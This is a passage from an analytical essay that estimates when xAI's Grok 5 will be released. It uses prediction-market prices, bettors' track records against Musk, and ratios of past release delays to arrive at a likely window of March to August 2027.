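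The April price comes from Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* and the June prices from ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026). In late April the chance had fallen 5.5 percentage points in a week. Musk had just announced Grok 4.4 and Grok 4.5 for May, which may have convinced traders that Grok 5 was further off.

Bettors were right to doubt a release by June, but very wrong about September. Someone who bet against that date at 17 cents would have got back nearly six times their money. SpaceX's statement two weeks earlier that Grok 5 was in training may have impressed the traders. The four Kalshi contracts together had attracted only about $10,000 in bets, so a few people could have set that price, which makes it not much more reliable than a poll of a few enthusiasts.

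Markets on Musk's better-known promises attract more money, and some people have made a business of betting against him. Small (2026), in *People Are Making Thousands on Betting Websites*, described David Bensoussan, who had made more than $36,000 on 12 bets related to Musk. One was a bet of almost $10,000 that Musk would not found a political party, which returned 10%. That return means the "no" contract cost about 91 cents:

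1 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.91

Other bettors already gave Musk only about a 9% chance, so Bensoussan risked far more than he could win. His success doesn't prove that bettors trust Musk too much, partly because journalists rarely write about people who lose such bets.

Prediction-market prices may be most useful in the last days before a release, because some traders could have inside information. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. A sudden rise in the price of a Grok contract might therefore be better evidence of an imminent release than another post by Musk.

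### A date for Grok 5

On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 5 should exceed Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". Three months from then is 10 February 2027, a horizon of 92 days. The 23 slip ratios can be used to turn this horizon into a range. Their median is 2.1, and about half of them lie between 1.30 (the 6th smallest) and 2.98 (the 18th).

early estimate: 92 × 1.30 ≈ 120 days, or 10 March 2027

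middle estimate: 92 × 2.1 ≈ 193 days, or 22 May 2027

late estimate: 92 × 2.98 ≈ 274 days, or 11 August 2027

If Grok 5 is like the earlier cases, it has about an even chance of coming out between March and August 2027, and the best guess is late May. The chance of a release by 10 February would be 4 in 23, or 17%. For 31 December, the date Musk gave investors in August, it would be about 4%, because only one of the 23 ratios was low enough. A range with about an 80% chance of including the release date would run from 28 January to 2 December 2027, based on ratios of 0.86 and 4.21.

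The late end of these ranges is probably too early, because three of the 23 ratios belong to Grok 5 itself and are still growing. If the model came out on 22 May, those three would all exceed 4, and the late estimate would move from August to November. Leaving them out would bring the middle estimate forward to 2 May but would ignore the evidence most relevant to this model.

Other evidence is mixed. Grok 4.8 is still in limited testing, and xAI will probably want to finish it first. Nobody outside the company knows whether Grok 5 has completed pretraining. But the new training software is now in use, and Musk could release a smaller model under the name Grok 5 whenever he likes. He could also drop the name, as he did with Grok 3.5.

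Musk's prediction that Grok 5 will be better than Opus 5.5 is more likely to come true than his predicted date, because he compared Grok 5 with one existing model, which will be eight months old by late May 2027.
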